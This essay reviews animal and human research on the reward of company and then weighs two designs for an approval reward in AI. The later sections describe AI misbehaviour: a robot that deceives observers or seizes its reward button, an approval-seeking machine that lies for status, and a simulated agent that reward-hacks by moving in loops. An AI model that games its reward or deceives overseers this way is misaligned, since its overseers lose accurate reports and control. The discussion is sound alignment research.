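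A mouse can't report whether it enjoys company, so researchers measure what it will return to or work for. In conditioned place preference, a mouse spends time with its cage mates on one kind of bedding and time alone on another. Researchers then let it move between the two by itself. If it stays longer on the bedding it associates with company, it presumably found company better than solitude. But it may be avoiding the bedding it associates with isolation, so the test can't distinguish between company being rewarding and isolation being unpleasant.

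Researchers record from one type of cell by using a virus to insert a gene into only those cells. The gene makes a protein that glows more brightly when the cell is active, and an optical fibre in the brain picks up the glow. The fibre measures the combined activity of many cells, while fine electrodes can record single cells.

In optogenetics, the inserted gene makes a protein that responds to light. Depending on the protein, light from the fibre either makes the cells fire or silences them. Making them fire shows whether their activity is enough to change behaviour, and silencing them shows whether the behaviour normally depends on them. Brain scans in people can't show either. The experiments still need controls for movement, because a mouse that runs around more will also meet other mice more often.

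### From oxytocin to dopamine

Oxytocin is a hormone that also carries signals within the brain. Gül Dölen and colleagues (2013) used place preference to study how it makes company rewarding. They found that oxytocin acts through serotonin to cause a lasting weakening of the excitatory inputs to cells in the nucleus accumbens. When they deleted the oxytocin receptor from the dorsal raphe nucleus, a brainstem region that sends serotonin to the accumbens, mice no longer preferred the place they associated with company. Blocking one type of serotonin receptor in the accumbens also removed the preference.

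Other researchers have focused on dopamine, which the accumbens receives from the ventral tegmental area (VTA). Gunaydin, Grosenick and colleagues (2014), in *Natural Neural Projection Dynamics Underlying Social Behavior*, recorded from dopamine cells in the VTA of female mice while an unfamiliar mouse visited their cage for five minutes. Activity rose sharply when the mouse investigated the visitor, and these increases shrank over repeated encounters.

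The cells seem to respond to more than novelty. A new object produced peaks of similar size to those for a visitor (13.7% compared with 16.4%), but the peak for a visitor usually came as the mouse approached or investigated, and a higher peak predicted a quicker return, whereas the peak for an object usually came as the mouse withdrew, and a higher one predicted a slower return.

Making the cells fire in short bursts increased the time mice spent investigating a visitor (p = 0.03), and silencing the cells reduced it (p = 0.04). Neither changed how long they investigated an object. The evidence is modest, with 10 to 18 mice in each group, but it became more convincing when Gunaydin and colleagues separated the cells by where their fibres end. Stimulating the fibres that end in the accumbens made mice more sociable. Stimulating those that end in the prefrontal cortex didn't, although there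 were only seven mice in each group, and mice avoided the place where they received this stimulation. Dopamine from the VTA can therefore lead mice to approach or avoid something, depending on where it is released.

The published statistics for the accumbens fibres contain a mistake, because a test value of 7.11 doesn't match the stated p-value of 0.039, but a second method of stimulating the same pathway gave a similar result (p = 0.02).

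Hung and colleagues connected oxytocin to this pathway in *Gating of social reward by oxytocin in the ventral tegmental area* (2017). Oxytocin cells in the hypothalamus, a small region near the base of the brain, became more active when mice socialised. Stimulating these cells, or just their fibres in the VTA, made mice more sociable, and silencing the fibres made them less so. Oxytocin also increased the excitatory input to the VTA's dopamine cells. According to Stanford Medicine's *Study shows how love hormone spurs sociability* (2017), disrupting the pathway didn't impair movement or reduce the mice's appetite for cocaine, so the mice had not become sluggish or lost interest in rewards in general.

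In contrast to some other experiments, *NAc-VTA circuit underlies emotional stress-induced anxiety-like behavior*, which studied mice that had witnessed the defeat of others, found that social interaction did not require dopamine cells in the VTA. The VTA contains several kinds of dopamine cell with different connections, so two experiments may affect different mixtures of them. Mice may also approach each other for reasons other than reward, such as to check for a threat.

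### A prediction error for company

Animals show more clearly that company is rewarding when they work for it than when they simply approach another animal. Solié, Girard and colleagues (2022), in *VTA dopamine neuron activity encodes social interaction and promotes reinforcement learning*, trained mice to press a lever that opened a barred door to another mouse. Most learned to do this over 10 days of training, and the researchers then tested them for another 15 days.

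If dopamine cells signal prediction errors, their response should move from the reward to whatever predicts it. Once a mouse has learned that pressing the lever opens the door, the cells should respond mostly to the press and very little to the door opening. If the door stays shut, their activity should dip.

The recordings matched this pattern. Early in training, 38% of the cells became more active when company was available and 18% when the mouse pressed the lever. Later, 17% responded to company and 33% to the lever. When the researchers unexpectedly withheld company after a press, activity dropped well below normal about two to six seconds later, when the mouse would have been with its companion. It also dropped when a mouse ran to the door without having pressed the lever.

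In the mice, the response to the same event changed as the animals came to expect it. This is better evidence for a social prediction error than the scans of people learning who likes them, which couldn't clearly separate the error from approval itself.

Solié and colleagues also silenced the dopamine cells whenever a mouse reached its companion. Control mice pressed the lever more over the following days, while the mice whose cells were silenced showed no significant change on average. As in the acetaminophen diary experiment, this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two groups' changes, but it fits the results of Gunaydin and colleagues. In *A dopaminergic reward prediction error signal shapes maternal behavior in mice*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022) also found that dopamine cells in the VTA gradually refine how mice retrieve straying pups, through the same kind of learning.

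The lever is clearly a learned reward, but company seems more like a primary one. The mice still pressed the lever for company behind a barred door after weeks of sessions, even though it brought them no food. If company were a learned reward, its effect should have faded by then, unless it fades very slowly.

### Loneliness as a kind of hunger

Hunger grows when an animal goes without food and shrinks when it eats. Researchers call a need like this homeostatic, and several groups have asked whether the need for company works the same way.

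Suppose the need for contact grows by 1 unit for each day alone, each minute of contact removes 10% of the remaining need, and pleasure equals the amount removed. The first minute then gives 0.1 units of pleasure after one day alone and 0.5 units after five days. After 20 minutes, contact has removed about 88% of the need, and further contact brings little pleasure.

Prediction errors would also make steady company less pleasing, but only because the animal learns to expect it. A day alone needn't change what the animal expects from its companions, but a homeostatic need for company returns without any learning.

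Gillian Matthews and colleagues (2016) studied dopamine cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, the region that also supplies the accumbens with serotonin. After a mouse spent a day alone, the connections onto these cells had changed, and the cells became more active when the mouse met another. Activating the cells increased the mice's preference for company, but the mice also avoided the place where the cells had been activated. Silencing the cells prevented the usual increase in sociability after isolation. These results suggest that the cells' activity produces an unpleasant state, something like loneliness, that drives mice to seek company. Alternatively, the cells may signal arousal in response to anything important.

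### Cells for isolation and reunion

Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found a clearer parallel with hunger. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) identified two groups of cells in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus, one active when a mouse is alone and the other when it is reunited with companions. Their 2023 preprint describes most of the experiments in detail.

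Researchers separated young female mice from their sisters for up to five days. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more it sought contact when reunited, and this rebound faded during the reunion. The rebound was strong in one strain, moderate in three, and weak or absent in two. Its strength did not match each strain's sensitivity to stress.

| | Isolation cells | Reunion cells |
|---|---|---|
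| Effect of making them fire | Mice with plenty of company sought more | Isolated mice sought less contact at reunion |
| Effect of silencing them | The rebound shrank | The rebound did not change |
| Response to a place where they fire | Mice avoided it | Mice preferred it |

The isolation cells did not respond to restraint or lack of food, so they don't just signal general distress. Most of the reunion cells are inhibitory and appear to connect directly to the isolation cells, so reunion can turn off the isolation signal. The reunion cells also send fibres to the VTA, and dopamine rose in a burst in the accumbens when mice reunited. Dulac told The Transmitter, in *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, that needs such as hunger have "some type of 'counter'" that tracks how much an animal has to restore. In mice, the counter for company seems to have separate cells for the need and its satisfaction.

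The evidence for the reunion cells is weaker, because silencing them should have prolonged the rebound but did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may not have reached all the cells, or that mice have other ways of becoming sated.

These results also bear on a question Leary and Gabriel left open, whether the need to belong is mainly a wish for acceptance or a fear of rejection. In mice, isolation appears to be punishing and reunion rewarding, and different cells contribute to each. A model of the drive would therefore need both a penalty and a reward, though we can't tell from mice whether the same is true of rejection and acceptance in people.

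### What counts as company

The researchers housed sisters on either side of a perforated divider to find out how a mouse can tell it has company. The sisters could hear and smell each other but not touch. After three days, they rebounded about as strongly as mice that had been completely alone. Mice that couldn't detect certain pheromones still rebounded and became sated normally, but a drug that dulled the sense of touch made the rebound last longer.

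The researchers then gave isolated mice a plastic tunnel lined with soft cloth. After running through it 30 times, the mice sought less contact with other mice. Running through a bare tunnel had no such effect. While a mouse was in the cloth tunnel, more than 90% of its isolation cells became less active and about 35% of its reunion cells became more active.

Touch is therefore a large part of what the circuit measures, at least in this strain, which goes blind by weaning. Mice from a less sociable strain did not prefer the cloth tunnel. The mice that did prefer it were responding to a piece of cloth, much as people in Cyberball responded to a computer that threw them the ball. Soft fabric could partly satisfy a machine built with only a copy of this circuit.

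Other recent studies link touch and isolation to the oxytocin and dopamine pathways:

- *Oxytocin signaling in the ventral tegmental area mediates social isolation-induced craving* (2025) found that mice sought more company after a week of isolation in adolescence, and traced this to oxytocin acting in the VTA.
- *Attachment Theory*, a 2026 review, describes experiments on 15-day-old mouse pups. Separation from the mother kept their oxytocin cells active, and the pups needed this activity to seek closeness when she returned.
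- In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, body contact activated dopamine cells in rats. Rats that had earlier had company showed a weaker dopamine response when they later sought cocaine, so one reward may partly substitute for another.

### Ten hours alone

*Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (Tomova, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared isolation with hunger in people. Forty sociable adults spent ten hours alone without social media, email or fiction. On another day, they went ten hours without food. After each session, they lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities, and flowers.

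Isolation made 36 of the 40 participants feel lonelier. Their craving for company averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 80 for food after fasting, and it varied more from person to person.

The scans support the comparison less clearly than the title suggests. The researchers had predicted that the substantia nigra and VTA, neighbouring midbrain regions rich in dopamine cells, would respond more strongly to social pictures after isolation. Across these regions as a whole, the response was not significantly higher after isolation than after fasting (p = 0.50). It was higher only in the midbrain voxels that had responded most to reward and novelty in a separate task (p = 0.01).

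Even there, the response was not significantly higher than on an ordinary day. The clearest change after isolation was a weaker response to food. Deprivation may therefore work partly by reducing interest in other things. The weaker response to food also makes boredom an unlikely explanation, because bored people should have found pictures of their favourite food more appealing.

Tomova and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish pictures of food from pictures of flowers using hungry people's midbrain activity, then tested whether it could distinguish social pictures from flowers. It was correct 54.2% of the time after isolation and 53.4% on an ordinary day (chance was 50%). These accuracies did not differ significantly, so the classifier doesn't show that isolation made the midbrain's response to social pictures more like a hungry person's response to food. A more direct comparison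 of activity patterns supported that idea, though not strongly (p = 0.025).

People who craved company more before the scan had stronger midbrain responses to social pictures (a correlation of 0.36), but craving reported during the scan was almost uncorrelated with those responses (0.05). People who were lonelier before isolation craved company less after it and had weaker midbrain responses. This doesn't fit a simple thermostat model, in which people with the largest shortage of company should want it most. Long-term loneliness may reduce how much company people seek, or people with a weaker drive for company may end up lonelier.

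The experiment is good evidence that being alone makes people want company, but only suggestive evidence that the brain processes this desire as it processes hunger. Nobody rejected the participants, and they knew when the isolation would end, so their craving did not come from a loss of relational value.

### Voles without oxytocin receptors

Mice don't form lasting bonds with a mate, but prairie voles do. Pairs huddle, raise their young together and attack strangers. In the standard test, a vole can visit its partner or an unfamiliar vole of the opposite sex, each tethered in its own area, and researchers record where the vole spends its time.

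For decades, evidence from several kinds of experiment suggested that these bonds depend on oxytocin. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a narrative review, reports that infusing oxytocin into the brains of female voles made them prefer a partner, and that adding a drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor prevented this. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* reports that prairie voles also have more oxytocin receptors in the accumbens and other reward regions than montane voles, which have many mates.

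Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to breed three lines of voles without a working oxytocin receptor. They housed each one with a normal vole of the opposite sex for a week and then ran the partner test. In all three lines, males and females spent more time with their partner than with a stranger, much as normal voles did. The experiments involved about 100 mutant voles, two designs of test chamber and three laboratories, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

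The mutants also cared for their young, and mothers could nurse, unlike mice without the receptor. But fewer of the mothers' pups survived to weaning, and those that did weighed less. In one line, mutant males did not attack strangers significantly more often than partners, although that comparison included only eight mutants.

Berendzen and colleagues suggest two main ways to reconcile this with the earlier work. The drugs may have also acted on other receptors, such as those for vasopressin, a closely related hormone, or voles that grow up without the receptor may develop another way to bond. The researchers found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin to suggest such compensation, but could not rule out subtler changes.

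Compensation seems the better explanation, because other researchers had also impaired bonding by using viruses to reduce the number of oxytocin receptors in the accumbens, and a drug that hits the wrong receptor can't explain that result. The week of cohabitation could also hide a smaller role for oxytocin, since voles that bonded more slowly would have caught up by the time of the test. Removing the receptor from particular brain regions in adult voles, and testing them after one day as well as seven, would address both possibilities.

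The dispute doesn't refute the mouse experiments, in which researchers silenced oxytocin fibres in animals that had developed normally. It does show that "necessary" is ambiguous, because a vole that grows up with the receptor may depend on it to bond even if the species can bond without it. If bonding can survive the loss of one of its main signals, it may well have more than one mechanism. That would also help to explain why trials of oxytocin as a treatment for social difficulties in people have had mixed results.

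### Company is not approval

The animals in these experiments sought company, touch or a mate. None of the tests shows that they wanted others to think well of them or could represent another animal's opinion.

Solié and colleagues distinguished reciprocal contact, in which the recorded mouse took an active part, from contact it received passively. Reciprocal contact activated 53% of the dopamine cells, and passive contact only 7%. If mice found another mouse's interest rewarding in itself, passive contact would probably have activated more cells. But attention from an unfamiliar mouse can also be a threat, so this is weak evidence that mice don't value it. A better experiment would give a mouse the same amount of touch from two familiar companions, one that seeks the mouse out and one that has to be coaxed.

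The evidence that company is innately rewarding is still much stronger in mice than in humans. Particular types of hypothalamic cell respond to isolation and reunion, and mouse strains that live in the same conditions differ in how strongly they react to these. The mice had all grown up with mothers and siblings, so early experience may have shaped what the cells respond to, and strains may differ in how mothers treat their pups. But the brain regulates the need for company alongside hunger and thirst, so that need is unlikely to be entirely learned.

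People also have a preoptic area in the hypothalamus, so they probably have some innate reward for company or touch. Approval could be a separate innate reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes a circuit for such a reward in the human hypothalamus. The mouse work makes that location more plausible but doesn't show that any cell there responds to approval. Approval could instead be a learned reward that gets its value by predicting company, as the lever did for Solié's mice.

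Gewirtz and Baer found that praise works better on children who have just been alone. This fits both possibilities, because a sign of food also matters more to a hungry animal. A useful follow-up would give some children affectionate company without praise, then test how hard they work for praise. If the company reduced the effect of praise as much as earlier praise does, approval would look like a learned sign of company. If the children still worked as hard for praise as before, approval would look more like a need of its own.

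## Two designs for an approval reward in a machine

In most of the experiments on approval, participants already knew what the signal meant. They saw a thumbs-up, for example, and the self-esteem equation counted it as 1. Outside the laboratory, a brain or a robot has to work out from light, sound and touch alone that someone is there, that this person is pleased, and what the person is pleased about.

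Two designs deal with different parts of this problem. Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute has sketched how the human brain might recognise approval, and hopes to adapt the mechanism for machines. Frieda Rong and Max Kleiman-Weiner built a program that learns from a caregiver's approval and keeps acting on it after the caregiver has gone, but they did not address how a machine would recognise approval.

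### Why genes can't simply specify approval

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) divides the brain into two parts. The cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum learn during a person's life, starting from more or less random connections. Genes specify how the hypothalamus and brainstem work, and these regions produce the primary rewards.

Everything a person knows about other people is stored in the part of the brain that learns. A woman might be delighted to hear that Xiu finds her attractive but indifferent to the same news about Fang. Her brain represents both facts as patterns of learned connections, which differ between brains, so her genes can't specify in advance which pattern should trigger a reward. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

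### From a face to a feeling

The proposed solution has four parts:

1. **Innate detectors.** Circuits in the brainstem respond to simple patterns in faces, voices, movement and touch. They are crude, in the way that a spider detector might also respond to a centipede. Any of them can switch on a signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem that means, roughly, "I am thinking of another person".
2. **Learned predictors.** Small groups of cells, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, learn which thoughts go with an innate signal. They correct themselves by the difference between their output and the signal. Once they have learned that a friend's name or footsteps go with the friend, their output can switch on the signal by itself, even if the friend is miles away.
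3. **Involuntary attention.** Someone who notices a spider while daydreaming about Taylor Swift should learn to fear spiders, not Taylor Swift. An innate reflex pulls attention to the spider first, so the predictors learn from the right thought. They stop learning when attention is elsewhere.
4. **A brief reading of someone else's feelings.** When a person comes to mind, attention leaves one's own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. Whatever feeling is active in the cortex at that moment probably belongs to the other person.

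The fourth part needs more explanation. Most of the time, one of a woman's predictors learns the trivial fact that her idea of feeling pleased goes with actually being pleased. Her own body provides the right answer, so the predictor is easy to train. When a colleague smiles at her, her attention turns to him, and his pleased look activates her idea of feeling pleased. The predictor responds as it would to her own pleasure, but the other-person signal is on, so the hypothalamus can use the response as information about him.

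Learning has to stop during this reading. The colleague's pleasure doesn't come with the usual state of her own body, so the predictor would otherwise gradually unlearn the connection.

Byrnes warns that such short shifts of attention are hard to notice, even in hindsight. That may well be true, but it means that everyday experience can't easily count against the theory.

The hypothalamus then turns the reading into a reward. Byrnes draws this as a diagram, but a simplified version is

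reward = friendliness × arousal × apparent pleasure

Friendliness is positive for people she regards as friends and negative for enemies. Arousal is the brief jump in alertness when she recognises someone, which reflects how much is at stake. Suppose her neighbour and her boss both seem pleased (0.8) and she feels equally friendly towards them (0.5). If her arousal is 0.2 for the neighbour and 0.9 for the boss, the neighbour's pleasure is worth 0.08 to her and the boss's 0.36.

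### Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward

This circuit doesn't detect what the other person is pleased about. Byrnes thinks it doesn't have to, because the innate detectors respond most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face us or says "hey". The other person is usually thinking about us at those moments. So the circuit mostly rewards us when people seem pleased while attending to us, and we learn to want their approval.

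In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person is thinking about me | The other person is not thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Approval Reward: I want them to be pleased with me | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy |
| **Enemy** | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer |

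Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward can conflict. Sympathy alone would give someone a reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to look away from suffering that is painful to watch. Approval Reward discourages both, because the friend would object to being drugged and other people would think badly of someone who looked away.

The theory has the advantage of explaining both compassion and the desire to be liked with one circuit. But eye contact is only a rough sign of what someone is thinking about. Someone who looks a friend in the eye while describing a wonderful holiday is pleased about the holiday, not the friend. If Byrnes is right, the friend should still experience this as a little like a compliment. Researchers could test that by showing people the same smile with a direct or an averted gaze and telling them that the smile was about something else. The theory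 predicts that people would still find the direct gaze more rewarding.

The relative strength of the two rewards could also differ between people, depending on when the circuit is active. Someone who barely reacts to a voice in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact would want approval more strongly than she feels compassion. Byrnes predicts that this pattern is more common in people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, but he hasn't checked and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

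Byrnes used to think that people want someone's approval in proportion to how much they admire that person. He now thinks the desire depends on how much seems to be at stake. His evidence is mostly anecdotal. For example, his nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

The experiments on exclusion don't fit Byrnes's circuit very well. In Cyberball, even exclusion by Ku Klux Klan sympathisers hurt, although the circuit's friendliness term should have weakened or reversed the response. However, the other players show no feelings, so the circuit has no pleasure or displeasure to detect. Byrnes lists loneliness and a general interest in other people as separate drives, and the pain of being left out may come from those. This is a reasonable defence, but it means the best-known experiments on rejection provide little evidence for his circuit.

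### Pride when nobody is watching

Someone who hands in a lost wallet may feel proud even if nobody knows about it. Byrnes explains this by arguing that the brain can produce a real reward in response to a thought.

*Social drives 1* points out that if the brain punished only the sight of a spider, a person would learn to solve the problem by closing her eyes. The learned predictors prevent this by triggering the punishment whenever she believes a spider is nearby. Similarly, someone who realises that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment feels pleased at that moment, although nothing around her has changed. Imagining a friend's approval can have the same effect. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, guesses that this happens thousands of times a day in most people.

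A learned reward normally fades if nothing follows it, so pride without any real approval should fade too. The proposal that predictors stop learning when attention is elsewhere could explain why pride persists. If they don't learn while a person is imagining a friend's approval, the friend's absence won't weaken the pride.

Pride could also discourage deception. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes supposes that Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh to think him honest, and a clever lie could achieve that. But as soon as Alex considers lying, he imagines how Hugh would feel about it, and the plan becomes unpleasant. Alex may still lie if he has a strong enough reason, but the imagined disapproval discourages him even if he is certain that Hugh will never find out.

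### Why a reward button would be different

An engineer could try to get the same result by pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. Byrnes thinks this would fail. If the engineer pressed the button secretly, the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules, and would be willing to deceive them. If the robot could see the button, it would learn to want the button pressed, and might eventually seize it.

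Suppose breaking a rule is worth 2 units to the robot and a press of the button is worth 5. The robot will follow the rule when the engineer is watching (5 is more than 2) and break it when alone (2 is more than 0). If planning to break the rule triggered imagined disapproval worth −3, breaking it would be worth a net −1, and the robot would follow the rule when alone too.

The button responds to what the engineer sees, so the robot loses no reward when it lies successfully. Approval Reward can penalise a plan before anyone carries it out, because it responds to what the agent is thinking. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but rewards based only on observed behaviour do have this weakness.

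### How much of the circuit is conjecture

Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and learned predictors, and fairly confident about the roles of attention and the brief reading of other people's feelings. He calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best".

That ranking seems right. Nearly all animals treat their own species differently from other things, for example when mating, fighting and parenting, so they must have some innate way to recognise it. Byrnes guesses that the other-person signal comes from the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus, the same general area where researchers found cells that respond to isolation and reunion in mice. But nobody has identified a cell group there that does what his theory requires.

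The other central parts are also hypothetical. Byrnes expects friendliness to depend on two groups of cells that inhibit each other, by analogy with hunger and fullness, but doesn't know where they are. The signal that another person seems pleased may not have its own cells.

Some animal experiments are compatible with the circuit but are only weak evidence for it. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only if they feel friendly towards it. Byrnes points out that a simpler mechanism could explain this helping, such as an innate reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak.

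Byrnes suggests that researchers look for the other-person signal by finding a detector, such as the one for faces, and then studying each group of cells that receives its output. That would be a good test of the first step, though finding such a signal wouldn't show that the brain uses it to read other people's feelings. In May 2026, he posted a third version of the paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, as a preprint. It is still theoretical, and he still describes it as a sketch.

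### The 2026 notes on building it

The machine Byrnes has in mind is a hypothetical one that would learn from rewards in much the same way as the brain. In July 2026, Byrnes published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which discusses how programmers might give it Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. They would have to do three things:

- **Label its concepts of human emotions.** The machine could learn about people by watching videos. Programmers would then search its internal workings for the concepts of pleasure and displeasure. Alternatively, they could give the machine emotions of its own, as in the human circuit.
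- **Make it think about people's feelings when it meets them.** Ordinary software for detecting faces and speech could replace the innate detectors.
- **Give it real people to please.** Videos could teach Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because nobody on the screen is thinking about the machine. For that, it would need conversations with people, and the programmers could choose whose approval counted.

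Byrnes would leave out the rewards for hurting enemies by having the machine treat everyone as a friend. But a machine that never felt spite might not recognise it in others if it used its own emotions to read theirs, as the human circuit does.

He has serious doubts about the result. Seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest, because people's reactions depend on how the machine comes across. So a machine that wanted a particular person's approval might become a status-seeker that lies to get it. Human honesty may also depend partly on the risk of getting caught, which would do little to deter a machine much more powerful than the people around it.

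Byrnes therefore prefers to start from a different drive, an innate dislike of confusion. He hopes that a machine with this drive and human-like social rewards would come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it, even when people didn't want to hear it. This is his favourite plan, but he writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail", adding that the alternatives seem even worse.

One problem he describes is when the machine should stop learning what counts as good. If it keeps learning from people's reactions, it may eventually find situations where those reactions no longer match what people really want. If it stops, its old lessons may lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's program stops learning what counts as good, and their experiments show the advantages of this and one way it can go wrong.

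### A caregiver who leaves

Children often keep behaving well after they leave home, even though their parents are no longer there to praise and correct them. To explain this, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose that children learn a model of what their caregivers reward and use it to reward themselves.

They tested this with a simulated agent in a five-by-five grid with a green square and three randomly placed obstacles. The agent could turn on the spot or move forward one square. Each forward move carried a penalty of 0.045, and a simulated caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 when the agent reached the green square. The layout then changed, and the agent could try again until it had used its 20 steps.

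Reaching a green square four moves away earns 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 while the caregiver is present. After the caregiver leaves, the same trip earns −0.18, so an agent that only maximises reward should stay where it is. An ordinary learning agent's performance fell rapidly to zero when the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another agent a second neural network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the state of the grid and the agent's action. The agent's total reward at each step was

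U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward from the environment, here only a penalty for moving. Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of it. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, so the internal reward replaces the caregiver's when the caregiver leaves. After that, this agent kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

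The programmers could also have preserved the behaviour by switching off the agent's learning when the caregiver left, so the next experiment is a better test. Agents trained with one obstacle and then had to deal with five. One agent continued to learn from its internal reward for another 6,000 episodes, a second stopped learning, and a third continued to receive the caregiver's real reward. The agent with the internal reward did significantly better than the one that had stopped learning (p < 0.05), and not significantly worse than the one with the real reward (p = 0.32). With only ten runs of each, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest difference between the internal and real rewards.

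The agent with the internal reward again beat the agent that had stopped learning on all but one of several hand-designed layouts. On the remaining layout, all the agents did about as well as possible.

The internal reward helps because recognising success is easier than planning how to achieve it. Extra obstacles change the best route, but reaching the green square looks much the same. Similarly, a child who has learned what honesty is can work out how to be honest in a new job. However, a green square is much easier to recognise than honesty, so the experiment doesn't show how well an internal reward would transfer when the goal looks different.

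### When the internal reward is wrong

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also trained the internal model on a twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, the agent reached the green square less often, but its internal reward rose because it had learned to move in loops that the model mistakenly rewarded. This is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

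Each doubling of the feedback the model received reduced its error about tenfold. If that held over the whole range, a twelfth of the feedback would make the error almost 4,000 times as large. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when one more piece of feedback is no longer worth getting. The rule is sensible, but a learner can't easily estimate the benefit of more feedback, because it depends on situations the learner hasn't met yet.

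In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent for helping. A boulder blocked a second player's path to the green square, and the agent earned a reward only when that player arrived. The agent kept moving boulders after the caregiver left if it had an internal reward, but otherwise stopped. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the "warm glow" people feel when they help someone. But the agent may have learned only to value pictures of the other player on a green square. If the other player had wanted to go somewhere else, the agent's reward would have given it no reason to help.

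A caregiver's praise can also be ambiguous. A parent would praise a child for moving the boulder, since that is the child's part of the job. But an agent that couldn't infer what the parent meant would learn from this praise that moving boulders is good in itself. The caregiver in these experiments avoided the problem by rewarding only the final result.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that developers train language models in a similar way. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and the language model then learns from the reward model.

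### What each design leaves out

The internal reward partly answers Byrnes's objection to a button, because a reward that began as a number from an observer can keep guiding an agent after the observer has gone. But the internal model learns whatever the caregiver rewarded, including any successful deception. It also scores the agent's actions and not its plans, so it can't make a lie unpleasant to consider, as imagined disapproval might.

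The two designs could work together. Byrnes's circuit might detect whether someone is present and how pleased they are, information that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner give their agent directly. Their internal model could then reward the agent when nobody is there, much as the learned predictors do in Byrnes's account. Their experiments show that the model can do this in a simple world, but Byrnes's circuit is still only a proposal.

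A designer would also have to decide whether to reward the level of approval or a change in it. The self-esteem experiments might seem to favour change, since self-esteem followed social prediction errors. But copying this into a reward would have an odd effect. If E is the expected approval and η is the learning rate, all the errors add up to

(E at the end − E at the start) / η

Suppose E starts at 0 and η is 0.1. A machine that receives approval 1,000 times in a row earns a total reward of about 10. A machine that receives no approval the first 900 times and approval the next 100 also earns about 10. If early and late rewards count equally, a machine rewarded for surprises would have no reason to prefer the first history to the second.

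Rewarding the level of approval avoids this, because the first machine would earn 1,000 and the second 100. Many reinforcement learning programs still compute prediction errors to learn from such a reward. Momentary self-esteem in people might similarly reflect a prediction error rather than the reward itself.

The table shows how much the evidence from people and animals helps with this and the designer's other choices.

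| What to specify | Byrnes | Rong and Kleiman-Weiner | How well the evidence settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Anyone the innate detectors pick out, weighted by friendliness and what is at stake | One caregiver, chosen in advance | Poorly. Exclusion by strangers, computers and despised groups all hurts, and it is unclear how much the relationship matters. |
| What cue shows approval | Apparent pleasure, especially with eye contact | A number | Poorly for approval. Better for company, since soft touch partly satisfies isolated mice. |
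| Level or change | Level of apparent pleasure | Level of reward | Partly. Momentary self-esteem follows surprises, but the effect of expectations is small and the baseline is unexplained. |
| How expectations adapt | Left to the brain's general learning system | Left to the learning program; the internal reward stays fixed | Roughly. Estimated learning rates differ between people and come mostly from one kind of task. |
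| How need rises and falls | Left to separate drives, such as loneliness | Not included | Well for company in some strains of mice, which seek more contact the longer they have been alone. Weakly for approval, where the main evidence is old experiments on praising children. |
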